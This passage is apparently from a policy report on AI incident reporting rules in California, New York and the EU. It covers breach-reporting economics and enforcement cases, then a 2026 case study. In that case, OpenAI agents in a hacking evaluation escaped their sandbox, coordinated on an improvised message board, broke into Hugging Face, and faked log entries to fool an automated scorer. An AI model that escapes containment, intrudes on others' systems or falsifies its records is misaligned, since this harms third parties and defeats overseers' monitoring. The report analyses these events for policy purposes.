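California's reports go to the state's cybersecurity centre, part of the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents. Large developers use the same portal to send their summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. SB 53 requires the office to review reports from developers but lets it decide whether to review those from the public. This discretion is a sensible safeguard against a backlog like the ICO's, though a report from a researcher with good evidence could go unread.

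Nobody outside California's government can yet tell how many reports have arrived. The state's official schedule for the anonymised yearly summary, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date and lists no summary as filed. Mission Local reported that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at an August 2026 hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

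The evidence of technical capacity is indirect. A cybersecurity centre should be able to follow an account of stolen weights or an agent's intrusion into a network. It is less clear that its analysts could judge whether a model's deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on the law, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, so the office is hiring people who know the subject. In August the Governor of California (2026) ordered the centre to set up an AI Cyber Defense Program, but the program's job is to use AI to find vulnerabilities and respond to cyberattacks, not to read developers' incident reports.

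The office has a poor record of writing up what it learns from other emergencies. According to LAist (2026), it has completed only six of the more than 100 after-action reports on disasters that it needed to complete since 2017. A wildfire report is a far larger job than a yearly summary of a few AI incidents, and different staff may write the two. But both are meant to help others learn from an event before the next one, and an office that is years behind on wildfire reports may also be slow to share lessons about AI agents.

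The office also lacks CISA's power to give orders. SB 53 does not authorise it to make a developer stop using a model, so an official who receives an alarming report can call the developer, alert another agency or pass the report to the governor. This may change. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations from November to expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. An early report would be much more useful to an official with that power, but developers would also have a new reason to avoid filing one.

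New York's office does not start receiving reports until January 2027, so it has no record yet. But it belongs to a department that has read 72-hour cyber reports for almost a decade and, as the insurers' case shows, has at least once turned them into a useful warning. Bank and insurance examiners know how to question a company about its controls, but they will need help understanding how models behave.

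On paper, the EU's AI Office is the best-equipped regulator. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists corrective actions among what signatories to the Code of Practice must report to the office. The updates due every four weeks let the office check whether the fix worked. The AI Act also lets the Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also write guidance, fund research and promote the use of AI in Europe, and only some work on the safety of large models. There appears to be no public count of the serious incident reports it has received.

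### What should follow an AI report

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American fields: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They distinguish between helping an industry learn from its mistakes and holding companies responsible for harm. Few systems do both well, because people who expect a penalty disclose less. Regulators therefore tend to run the compulsory systems, which cover deaths and serious injuries, while bodies without powers to punish often run the voluntary ones, which cover smaller events and near misses.

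Aviation has a widely admired voluntary reporting system. Pilots and other staff report safety problems to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes their names, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1975 and regularly warns the industry about hazards they reveal.

The railways copied the design, with NASA again receiving the reports, but it largely failed. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some left because they thought it achieved nothing. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, since they compete hard and guard technical details. The two cases are not equal evidence, though.

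The aviation regulator involved the industry from the start in designing its reporting programme, and it runs some of its other reporting programmes with labour unions, which hardly exist in AI. So the railways' experience is probably more relevant to AI.

California's system mixes the two models. Reporting is compulsory, but the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, is not a regulator, and the attorney general enforces the law. A developer might speak more freely to an emergency office than to a prosecutor, but SB 53 lets the office share the developer's report with other state agencies. The state therefore has less leverage than a regulator would, and still cannot promise developers the confidentiality that NASA promises pilots.

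How to triage the reports is still undecided. In the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues count the handling of incident information among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They see the law's main purpose as producing evidence for later policy. Reports used that way need to be stored carefully and compared, but some will describe emergencies that need an immediate response, and the office needs a way to tell quickly which are which.

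Wei and Heim's cases suggest how to sort reports. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a single contact point for reports of spills, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and it sends each report to the agency that can deal with it. In nuclear power, national systems filter reports and pass on those with lessons for other countries. An official in California could likewise begin by asking whether the incident is still going on and whether other developers or the public face the same danger. If the coding agent that edited its log is still running with the same permissions, the official should call the lab that day and ask what it has switched off. If the lab has already withdrawn the agent, it is more useful to compare the report with earlier ones and, if the agent's method could work at other labs, warn them without naming the first lab.

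Regulators should also reply to the developer. Under NIS2, national response teams are supposed to reply quickly to an early warning, whereas SB 53 does not require California's office to reply. Some railway companies stopped taking part because they saw no result from their reports. A frontier developer can't lawfully stop reporting, but it can put little detail in the "short and plain statement" that SB 53 requires.

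## Penalties, audits and protection for those who report

Reporting an incident is certain to hurt the developer, while concealing it brings a penalty only if somebody finds out and decides to act. Two economists have modelled this choice for data breaches, and their results help explain why regulators have found it so hard to punish late and missing reports.

### A model of the firm and the regulator

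*The economics of mandatory security breach reporting to authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2016) uses a principal–agent model, the standard way to analyse a party (the principal) that wants others (the agents) to do something it cannot fully observe. The principal is a regulator, and the agents are two identical firms. An earlier workshop version (Laube and Böhme, 2015) gives the full derivation.

Each firm decides how much to spend on security and whether to report a breach it has detected. The regulator decides how often to audit.

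| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The firm's spending on security, which makes a breach less likely |
| t | The probability that the firm reports a breach it has detected |
| a | The probability that the regulator audits the firm |
| q₁ | The direct cost of a breach, such as cleaning up the computers |
| q₂ | The cost of disclosure, including paperwork and lost reputation |
| S | The sanction when an audit finds an unreported breach |
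| ε | The probability that the firm fails to detect its own breach |
| γ | Interdependence: how easily one firm's breach spreads to the other |
| b | How well the regulator turns reports into useful advice for other firms |

A breach always costs the firm q₁. Reporting it adds q₂. Staying silent adds nothing unless an audit follows, and then the firm pays both q₂ and S, because the breach comes out anyway. The average loss from a breach is therefore

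L = q₁ + (1 − ε) × [t × q₂ + (1 − t) × a × (q₂ + S)] + ε × a × (q₂ + S)

The part in square brackets applies when the firm has detected the breach, and the last term applies when it has missed it. A firm that knows of a breach compares the cost of reporting, q₂, with the average cost of silence, a × (q₂ + S). It reports when

a ≥ q₂ ÷ (q₂ + S)

If disclosure would cost a clinic €100,000 and the sanction is €500,000, the clinic reports only if the chance of an audit is at least 100,000 ÷ 600,000, or 16.7%. Raising the sanction to €9.9 million lowers the necessary chance to 1%. Without any audits the clinic stays silent whatever the sanction. (The filing inequality in the discussion of over-reporting concerned a hospital unsure whether its breach was reportable. This clinic is sure.)

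In one case that Laube and Böhme work through, the direct cost, the disclosure cost and the sanction are all equal, and the regulator has to audit half of all firms. Germany had about 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012, which would mean 40,000 audits. Nieuwesteeg and Faure thought the Dutch regulator could manage about 360 a year.

A higher sanction lets the regulator audit less often, but it concentrates the cost on fewer of the firms that never noticed their breach. An audit in this model cannot distinguish these firms from those that hid a breach, so both pay q₂ + S when audited. If the regulator audits just often enough to make firms report, a firm that missed its breach pays q₂ on average, the same as a firm that reported. With a €500,000 sanction, one unaware clinic in six pays €600,000 in total. With the €9.9 million sanction, one in a hundred pays €10 million and may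 have to close.

The equations also imply that once firms report every breach they detect, the regulator ends up fining only firms that failed to report a breach because they hadn't detected it.

Laube and Böhme conclude that it may be difficult to set a sanction at which a reporting law does more good than harm. Excessive auditing or sanctions make firms overspend on security. Enforcement works best when breaches spread easily between firms, disclosure costs firms little, firms detect breaches reliably and the regulator gives useful advice. In 2015 they found no empirical evidence on the regulator's advice, and called such laws questionable without it. Kesari later found that reports to attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints, which strengthens the case for the laws but doesn't show that advice from officials was the reason.

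A companion paper, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015), separates spending on detection from spending on prevention. It predicts that firms under a reporting duty will spend too much on detection and too little on prevention, although some enforcement practices may shift money towards prevention. This is the opposite of the worry that a reporting duty discourages firms from looking for breaches. But much of the incentive to look comes from the threat of a sanction for breaches the firm missed, and if the reporting deadline starts only when a firm learns of a breach, a firm that missed one has usually not broken the reporting rule.

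Real regulators therefore have the opposite problem to the one in the model. They have to show that the organisation knew, or should have known. This spares organisations that were unaware, but it also gives those that hid what they knew an obvious defence, which is to claim they didn't know.

### European fines

The Irish regulator fined Twitter €450,000 in December 2020 for reporting a data breach two days late and documenting it poorly. It had first proposed a fine of between $150,000 and $300,000. Other countries' regulators objected that this was too low to deter anyone, and the German authorities suggested roughly €7 million to €22 million. The European Data Protection Board told the Irish regulator to raise the fine, without specifying an amount. The increased fine was still less than 1% of the legal maximum, which was 2% of Twitter's worldwide turnover, or about $60 million.

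Booking.com was fined €475,000 for reporting 22 days late, or about €22,000 a day. Twitter's fine came to €225,000 a day, although it also covered the company's record-keeping. Two cases from two regulators are too few to reveal a policy, but a company could not have used them to predict how much another week of delay would add to its fine.

The largest of these penalties for a faulty notification was part of the €251 million that the Irish Data Protection Commission (2024) fined Meta. Intruders had exploited a flaw in Facebook's "View As" feature between 14 and 28 September 2018 and gained access to about 29 million accounts, 3 million of them in Europe. Meta reported the breach the same month. The Commission fined it €8 million for leaving out information that the notification could and should have included, and €3 million for failing to document the breaches and the remedies well enough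 for the regulator to check them.

The other €240 million was for design failings that the Commission established in an inquiry it opened after Meta reported the breach. Meta could hardly have hidden a breach of that size, but a smaller company whose breach nobody else has noticed might conclude that it is safer to stay silent. Less than a twentieth of Meta's fine related to its reporting, so such a company may reasonably fear what an investigator would find more than any fine for reporting late.

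### American settlements and a conviction

In October 2013, Presence Health, a hospital network in Illinois, discovered that paper operating-room schedules with the details of 836 patients were missing. It notified the US Department of Health and Human Services 101 days later, 41 days after the HIPAA deadline, and blamed miscommunication among its staff. In January 2017 it agreed to pay $475,000. This was the department's first settlement over a late breach notification, and it came more than seven years after the notification rule took effect.

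The department has also penalised a hospital group for misclassifying a breach. Sentara Hospitals sent 577 patients' billing details to the wrong addresses but reported only eight of them, because it believed that a disclosure without medical information did not count as a breach. It maintained this view even after the department told it otherwise. In 2019 it settled for $2.175 million, which also covered a missing contract with its parent company. Sentara's partial report had given officials a reason to ask about the remaining patients.

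The Securities and Exchange Commission's best-known recent cases were about accuracy. In October 2024 four technology companies settled charges over how they had described intrusions linked to the SolarWinds attack. Unisys paid $4 million, Avaya $1 million, Check Point $995,000 and Mimecast $990,000. Unisys had described the risk of an intrusion as hypothetical when it knew intruders had taken gigabytes of its data. Avaya had said the intruder read a limited number of emails, without mentioning that the intruder had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage. None of the four was penalized for missing the four-day reporting limit, which the commission introduced in 2023, after the companies had made most of these statements.

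In May 2024, the Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, agreed to pay $10 million because its subsidiaries had not immediately told the SEC about a 2021 intrusion into a remote-access device. The company took four days to assess the intrusion and concluded that its effect was minimal, but the rule for exchanges requires immediate notice of a suspected intrusion unless the firm can conclude at once that the effect is minimal. This is by far the toughest treatment of a short delay among these cases, though it concerned a heavily supervised company under a rule that leaves little room for a preliminary inquiry.

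In 2020, a routine examination by New York's Department of Financial Services uncovered a data breach that Residential Mortgage Services had not reported. An intruder had entered the mailbox of an employee who handled borrowers' personal data in 2019. The company blocked the intruder but did not work out whose data the mailbox held, and it notified nobody. In 2021 it agreed to pay $1.5 million in a settlement that also covered a false certificate of compliance and a missing risk assessment. The same department will receive AI incident reports, but it does not examine AI developers the way it examines mortgage lenders.

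Uber deliberately concealed a breach. In November 2016, hackers told the company that they had copied its data, including records of 57 million users and drivers. Ten days earlier, its security chief, Joseph Sullivan, had testified to the Federal Trade Commission about a previous breach. Sullivan arranged for Uber to pay the hackers $100,000 through its programme for rewarding researchers who find flaws, and for them to sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Uber's new management disclosed the breach a year later. The company paid US states $148 million, and the Dutch regulator fined it €600,000 specifically for failing to report on time.

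A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the Federal Trade Commission's investigation and of misprision, the crime of concealing a felony someone else committed. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. Prosecutors could prove he knew of the felony because he had created documents to disguise it.

The case frightened security executives, but it is a narrow precedent for AI. Sullivan obstructed an investigation that was already open. If a lab failed to report that its model had deceived its monitors, there might be no investigation to obstruct and no felony to conceal. Hiding the theft of model weights would be closer to what Sullivan did, because the theft is a crime.

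### How often lateness leads to a penalty

The UK regulator issued no fines for the roughly 12,000 late reports in its figures since 2019. The Irish regulator found late reporting in two of its 2025 decisions. If about a third of that year's notifications were late, as in the UK, it made one such decision for every 1,100 late reports.

Enforcement Tracker's *Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*, an entry in a public database, ranks Meta's penalty ninth among 3,059 GDPR fines of every kind, an average of fewer than 400 a year across Europe. Regulators now receive 160,000 breach reports a year. If a third are late, that is about 53,000 late reports a year. Even if every fine had been for lateness, regulators would have punished less than 1% of late reports. If one fine in twenty concerned a late or missing report, the rate would be about one in 2,700.

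These estimates are rough because the database includes only fines that became public, the late share outside the UK is a guess, and some late reports had a lawful excuse. But the errors would have to be enormous to bring the rate of fines for late reports near 5%. An organisation that has already missed the deadline therefore runs little risk of a fine if it files. Regulators may prefer this, since punishing late reports would discourage organisations that miss the deadline from reporting at all.

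Nobody knows how many breaches organisations never report, so there is no comparable rate for them. Those that are discovered can be expensive, as one was for Uber.

### Using a report against its author

A company could be more willing to report if the report could not be used as evidence against it. Germany's *Federal Data Protection Act* (2017) provides this protection. In the English translation by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy, under section 43(4) a regulator needs the consent of the person who had to make a breach notification before using it in proceedings to fine them, and section 42(4) applies the same rule to criminal proceedings. Both clauses also protect certain relatives, which suggests that they come from the individual's right against self-incrimination.

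Germany's bar on using a company's breach notification to fine it still lets regulators fine the company for the breach if they have other evidence. Hackers stole the passwords, email addresses and pseudonyms of about 330,000 users of the chat site Knuddels, and the regulator of Baden-Württemberg fined the company €20,000. The stolen data was on offer on a file-sharing website, so there was evidence of the breach outside the company. *Das Sanktionsregime der Datenschutz-Grundverordnung*, a German research report on GDPR sanctions by Martin, Bile and colleagues, attributes the mild fine to the company's cooperation. Some German lawyers doubt that a national law may restrict fines under an EU regulation that contains no such restriction, so the protection is less dependable than its wording suggests.

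The American law on critical infrastructure, CIRCIA, has a more elaborate scheme. It bars federal, state and local governments from using information they obtained "solely through reporting" to CISA to regulate the company that reported, including through enforcement action. The reports are exempt from public records laws. Nobody can sue a company for filing one, and neither the report nor drafts written only to prepare it can be used as evidence in court.

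A company that doesn't report loses this protection in stages. If CISA believes a company has failed to report, it first asks for information, and an answer gets the same protection as a timely report, according to the enforcement provisions on govinfo. If the company does not answer adequately within 72 hours, CISA can issue a subpoena, which a court can enforce through contempt proceedings. CISA may pass what it obtains by subpoena to prosecutors or regulators, who may use it against the company. CIRCIA sets no fine for failing to report, so the main threat is losing this protection.

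None of this applies to mandatory reports yet, because the final rule is pending. Until it takes effect, companies that report to CISA voluntarily can seek protection from disclosure under an older programme, as Mascellino notes.

Filing a report does not remove a company's liability for the incident itself, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA proposes sweeping cyber incident reporting for U.S. companies*. This is the main reply to the objection that protecting reports rewards negligence. A hospital that ignored basic security for years could file on the third day and keep its own account of the failure away from the regulator, but a court could still use its server logs, emails and earlier security assessments, because the hospital did not create them solely for the report. The regulator could also act on a customer's complaint about the same breach.

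This reply is convincing for a hospital, where patients and an intruder leave other evidence. It is weaker for an AI lab whose agent edited a log during internal work. The report may be the only reason anyone outside knows about the event, so "solely through reporting" could cover almost all the evidence the state has. A sensible compromise would protect the developer's written account but leave the original logs open to inspection, and withdraw the protection if the developer reported late without a good reason. Reporting would still be a risk for the developer, but a smaller one than it is now.

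### Penalties and confidentiality in the AI laws

California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so smaller ones have the same duty to report but face no penalty under the act for ignoring it. The penalty covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk as well as failures to report, so the SEC's cases against Unisys and Avaya may be a better guide to enforcement than the cases about late reporting.

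New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Illinois attorney general receives incident reports directly, so a lab's lawyers will write that state's report cautiously, knowing that the attorney general might take the lab to court. Since they have to describe the same event to the other two states, they will probably be cautious in all three reports.

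The EU's maximum fine is much higher. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent infringements. Missing a deadline in the voluntary Code of Practice is not in itself an infringement, so the Commission would have to show that the developer failed to report "without undue delay" under Article 55. The Code's deadlines would be strong evidence of what that phrase means. National authorities impose the penalties for high-risk systems.

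Confidentiality protects developers from the public more than from the state. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records act, so journalists cannot use the act to obtain them. But SB 53, unlike CIRCIA, does not ban the use of a report in enforcement. The attorney general could therefore use a developer's own report to argue that the developer had broken its published safety framework.

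Letting developers file with a federal agency instead would not necessarily help them. CIRCIA's ban does not apply to a government that expressly accepts reports to CISA as meeting its own reporting rules. If California designated CIRCIA as equivalent for some incidents, it could probably then use those reports against the developers that filed them.

The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of fault. This helps a developer that wants to report before it knows the cause, because its lawyers can quote the statement if a claimant treats the report as a confession. But an authority can still use the facts in the report to start an inquiry, as the Irish regulator did after Meta's report. EU officials must also protect trade secrets, which limits who sees a report but not what the Commission can do with it.

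### Fines, reputation and investigation

California's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that only just counts as large, with revenue of $500 million. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, or $1 million about every 90 seconds. The EU's maximum of 3% of revenue would be $10.5 billion for Alphabet, which could matter even to a company of that size.

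The table applies Laube and Böhme's condition with "audit" taken to mean discovery by any route, such as through a whistleblower or a journalist. The amounts are invented, except for the legal maximums.

| Situation | Cost of reporting, q₂ | Sanction, S | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, routine report | $200,000 | $1 million | 17% |
| California, report delays a model's release | $5 million | $1 million | 83% |
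| The same, but discovered concealment also loses $50 million in business | $5 million | $51 million | 9% |
| EU maximum, developer with revenue of $50 billion | $5 million | $1.5 billion | 0.3% |

The 83% figure is too low if the developer can release the model before anyone finds out, because it then avoids the cost of the delay. It would save $5 million by staying silent and lose only $1 million if caught, so it would stay silent even if discovery were certain. The EU figure is too optimistic because it assumes the Commission would impose the maximum fine, whereas Twitter paid less than 1% of its maximum.

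Research on other industries suggests that large, visible companies worry more about their public standing than about fines. In interviews described by Martin and colleagues, managers of large pulp mills and chemical plants saw the loss of public acceptance as their greatest risk, well ahead of legal penalties. Managers of small plants that attracted less attention worried more about penalties. The exception among large plants was the main employer in a poor region, which was protected by its political influence. Frontier developers are highly visible, though some may also have political influence of that kind.

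Martin and colleagues also report that managers rarely calculate the odds as the formula assumes. Many assumed as a rule of thumb that violations come out sooner or later, which makes them more cautious than the real detection rate would justify. However, in experiments, American managers and business students were far less reluctant to break administrative rules than to pollute a river. A lab's staff could easily regard a 72-hour form as paperwork, particularly if nobody has been hurt.

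Damage to reputation is therefore probably the strongest threat under the state laws, and confidentiality makes it more effective. If a filed report stays private, filing does little harm to the developer's reputation, while concealment could damage it badly if discovered. In the model's terms, reputation then raises S without raising q₂. A leak of honest reports would quickly undo this effect.

Investigations can encourage or discourage reporting, depending on what triggers them. If they usually follow honest reports, as one did for Meta, companies have less reason to report. CIRCIA reserves subpoenas for companies that do not answer, which gives companies a reason to come forward. In Europe the threat of investigation is probably stronger than the threat of a fine, because the Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and a lab would lose European sales long before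 it finished appealing a fine.

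## How AI labs reported the agent intrusions of 2026

The first hard cases for the AI reporting rules came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI agents had entered other organisations' systems without permission. In an ordinary data breach, the company that was attacked files the report, but in these cases the lab was the source of the intrusion. The victim could notice it first, and the lab had to find out both that an attack had happened and that its own software was responsible.

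### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The best-documented case is OpenAI's. During an internal test of hacking ability, agents running OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

- **Late May:** An internal team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board and notices agents reaching the internet when they should not.
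- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to agents in a hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advise that nobody needs to stop the run.
- **4–5 July:** Heavy agent activity knocks out an internal software service. OpenAI opens a security incident and finds that someone has gained administrator-level control of the service.
- **7 July:** With fixes in place, OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations. The agents are back on the internet the next day.
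- **11–13 July:** Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face, which has detected and stopped the intrusion itself, announces it. It says that an AI agent system carried out the attack but that it does not know which model was behind it.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** Another alert reveals unexpected agent behaviour inside OpenAI. Nobody yet connects it to Hugging Face.
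- **20 July:** OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, compares notes with Hugging Face and concludes that its agents were probably the attackers.
- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses its role publicly.
- **26 August:** OpenAI publishes its technical report. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, publish a separate one.

Once OpenAI had made the connection, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day. That is faster than any of the AI laws require, and there is no sign of strategic delay. OpenAI was slower before then, when it had several warnings about its agents but kept testing them.

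Hugging Face's announcement was useful even though it was incomplete. The company published it five days after the intrusion began, when it did not know who had attacked it and was still checking whether customers' data was affected. When OpenAI's responders called on 20 July, Hugging Face could tell them that it had already replaced two of the credentials they had found and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI would probably have called without the announcement, since the credentials belonged to Hugging Face, but the announcement helped both sides see at once that they might be looking at the same incident.

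### When OpenAI became aware

The table gives the dates on which a regulator could plausibly decide OpenAI became aware of the incident, and when a 72-hour or 15-day limit starting on each date would have expired. It leaves aside for now whether any law required a report.

| Date | What somebody at OpenAI knew | End of 72 hours | End of 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents were communicating and reaching the internet without permission | 29 May | 10 June |
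| 27 June | Suspicious internal activity came from agents in a hacking evaluation | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July | An internal service had suffered an administrator-level compromise | 8 July | 20 July |
| 17 July | An AI agent system had attacked Hugging Face | 20 July | 1 August |
| 19 July | Agents in a hacking evaluation were again behaving unexpectedly | 22 July | 3 August |
| 20 July | OpenAI's agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |

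The reporting deadline for the Hugging Face intrusion cannot run from any of the first three dates, because the intrusion had not happened yet. Those dates matter only if the law requires a lab to report an escape inside its own network, whether or not an outside intrusion follows.

20 July is the natural date for OpenAI's awareness of the intrusion under a reasonable-belief test, though a strict regulator could argue for 17 July. By then OpenAI knew that AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the agents it was running on hacking tasks had already compromised one of its own services. The Dutch regulator dated Booking.com's awareness from evidence not much stronger than this. The choice makes little difference here, because OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July would have been one day late counting from 17 July and on time counting from 20 July or later.

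For the earlier escape, a 72-hour report on the compromise found on 5 July would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face. A 15-day report would have been due on 20 July, a week after they had finished. This is one of the few real cases, in either breach law or AI law, where a short deadline would have fallen before the harm and a long one after it.

A notice on 8 July might not have made a difference. The official who received it would have had to understand it, see that the agents might go further and persuade OpenAI to stop the evaluations. OpenAI had better information and more expertise, and it had restarted them on 7 July. An outsider who was not trying to finish the evaluations could at least have questioned that decision.

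OpenAI's account also shows that what staff know may not reach a company's leaders. According to the technical report, the leaders who handled the July compromise did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Yet a team had seen an agent using it in late May, and the responders on 27 June had also identified it. HIPAA treats any employee's knowledge as the organisation's, so under its rule OpenAI would have been aware from late May. Under a rule like the SEC's, which depends on a decision by senior people, it might not have been aware even on 5 July. The Irish regulator rejected a similar argument from Twitter about a bug report that did not reach the right officer.

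OpenAI published two documents on 26 August that differ slightly in how much blame the company accepts. In the technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), the shorter account for general readers, uses "should" instead of "could".

Detection also failed, although OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour. The software covered most of OpenAI's internal coding agents but did not run on the hacking evaluations. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the evaluations to measure what the models could do.

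### What the outside investigators agreed to leave out

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist to study the incident on its premises. They report their findings and the terms of the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in cases marked in the text.

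The agreement covered seven questions about the models and their behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded OpenAI's own investigation process, the effectiveness of its safeguards and its plans for preventing a repeat. These limits left out almost everything a regulator would want to know about when OpenAI became aware of the intrusions. The period began after the late-May sighting and ended before the week in which OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible. The alert of 27 June and the compromise of 5 July fell inside the period, but the questions did not cover OpenAI's handling of them.

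The investigators' analysis, which Fortune (2026) describes as 91 pages long, is valuable on what the agents did, but the only detailed account of what OpenAI's staff did with the warnings is OpenAI's own. Mission Local quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, as saying there is "an open question of what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it". The Irish regulator struggled with the same question about Twitter's much simpler bug, even though it could legally insist on answers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation of the hack, and the investigation may eventually produce a dated record that does not depend on what OpenAI chooses to publish.

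The investigation also suggests roughly how long it takes to establish the facts. The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but they came back twice for more data and revised their report substantially each time. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The researchers had to rely on AI models to read most of the records, and they caught those models making mistakes. OpenAI (2026) also expanded its own account a week after its first disclosure, adding that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. A company could easily have sent a first notice of such an event within 72 hours, but it could not have sent a complete report in that time, or even within 15 days.

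Many of the agents had the goal of tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records the researchers examined contained faked entries. All the fakes they found were small, obvious tests. Human intruders also delete logs, but an AI lab's incident report may rest mainly on records that the agent it describes was able to alter, so a regulator should ask how the lab checked them.

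### California: below the threshold

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, gave the first official answer on whether SB 53 required a report. He said that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody had been hurt.

The fourth category, deception of the developer, is less clear-cut. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI's evaluation measured hacking skill. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes this exclusion too broadly when it explains the outcome partly by saying that the exclusion covered OpenAI's evaluation.

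Other parts of the definition give OpenAI better reasons for not reporting. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell from the agents' written reasoning, the agents tampered with their records to fool the automated scorer, not the staff. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that cheating on a test is not the same as subverting the developer's monitoring, and that an intrusion at another company to get test answers did not demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

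Both points can be disputed. OpenAI used the scorer and the records, among other things, to keep track of its models. It also called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that models now have capabilities that make loss-of-control incidents possible. Those public statements would make it somewhat hard for OpenAI to argue in court that the incident revealed no added danger.

Snow also gave his view sixteen days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published detailed evidence of tampering in their reports. LawAI, a legal research institute, concludes in a commentary that the answer under the state laws "seems far from clear". This uncertainty is unsurprising, since no court has interpreted the fourth category.

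The New York and Illinois laws use the same definition, so their 72-hour reporting period would never have started, even if the laws had been in force.

### The EU: a report without a settled duty

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. At the end of July, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents before making them public, according to a news report carried by Euronext. OpenAI must therefore have done so by 21 July, one day after it made the connection. The Code of Practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

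Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the incident. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Lawfare, 2026), Bastians and Herbosch argue that it did, but that future incidents may not be reportable. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the think tank cep, Küsters thinks the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market.

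Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the act until a company places the model on the market or puts it into service, but the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a test that was supposed to be contained (MLex, 2026). The act defines real-world testing as a trial that someone sets up to gather data. OpenAI had not planned such a trial, though an agent loose in Hugging Face's live systems was arguably in the real world in the ordinary sense. Read literally, the rule would cover a careful field trial but not an accidental escape, which is unlikely to be what legislators wanted.

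A second difficulty is that the duties in Article 55 may depend on which model was responsible. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that these duties begin when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI says the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that it never meant to release. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents to that model. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, although the test versions lacked some of the usual safeguards. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

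The involvement of both a commercial model and a research model helps explain how Bastians and Herbosch can be right about both this incident and later ones. The link to a commercial model gives the AI Office a basis for requiring a report. If the research model had acted alone, the case for a duty to report would have been much weaker, though Hugging Face would have suffered nearly the same damage. A reporting duty should not depend on whether one agent in twenty ran on a released model.

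Even if the act applies, the event has to count as a serious incident. Nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed, so it would have to qualify as serious harm to property or as a violation of fundamental rights, such as data protection. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines and replace credentials, and the agents took source code. The act sets no numerical threshold for "serious", so whether this qualifies is a matter of judgment.

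Because OpenAI reported, nobody had to settle these questions. That was good for the AI Office in July, but the next developer is still free to interpret the act differently.

### The German wiki and RubyGems

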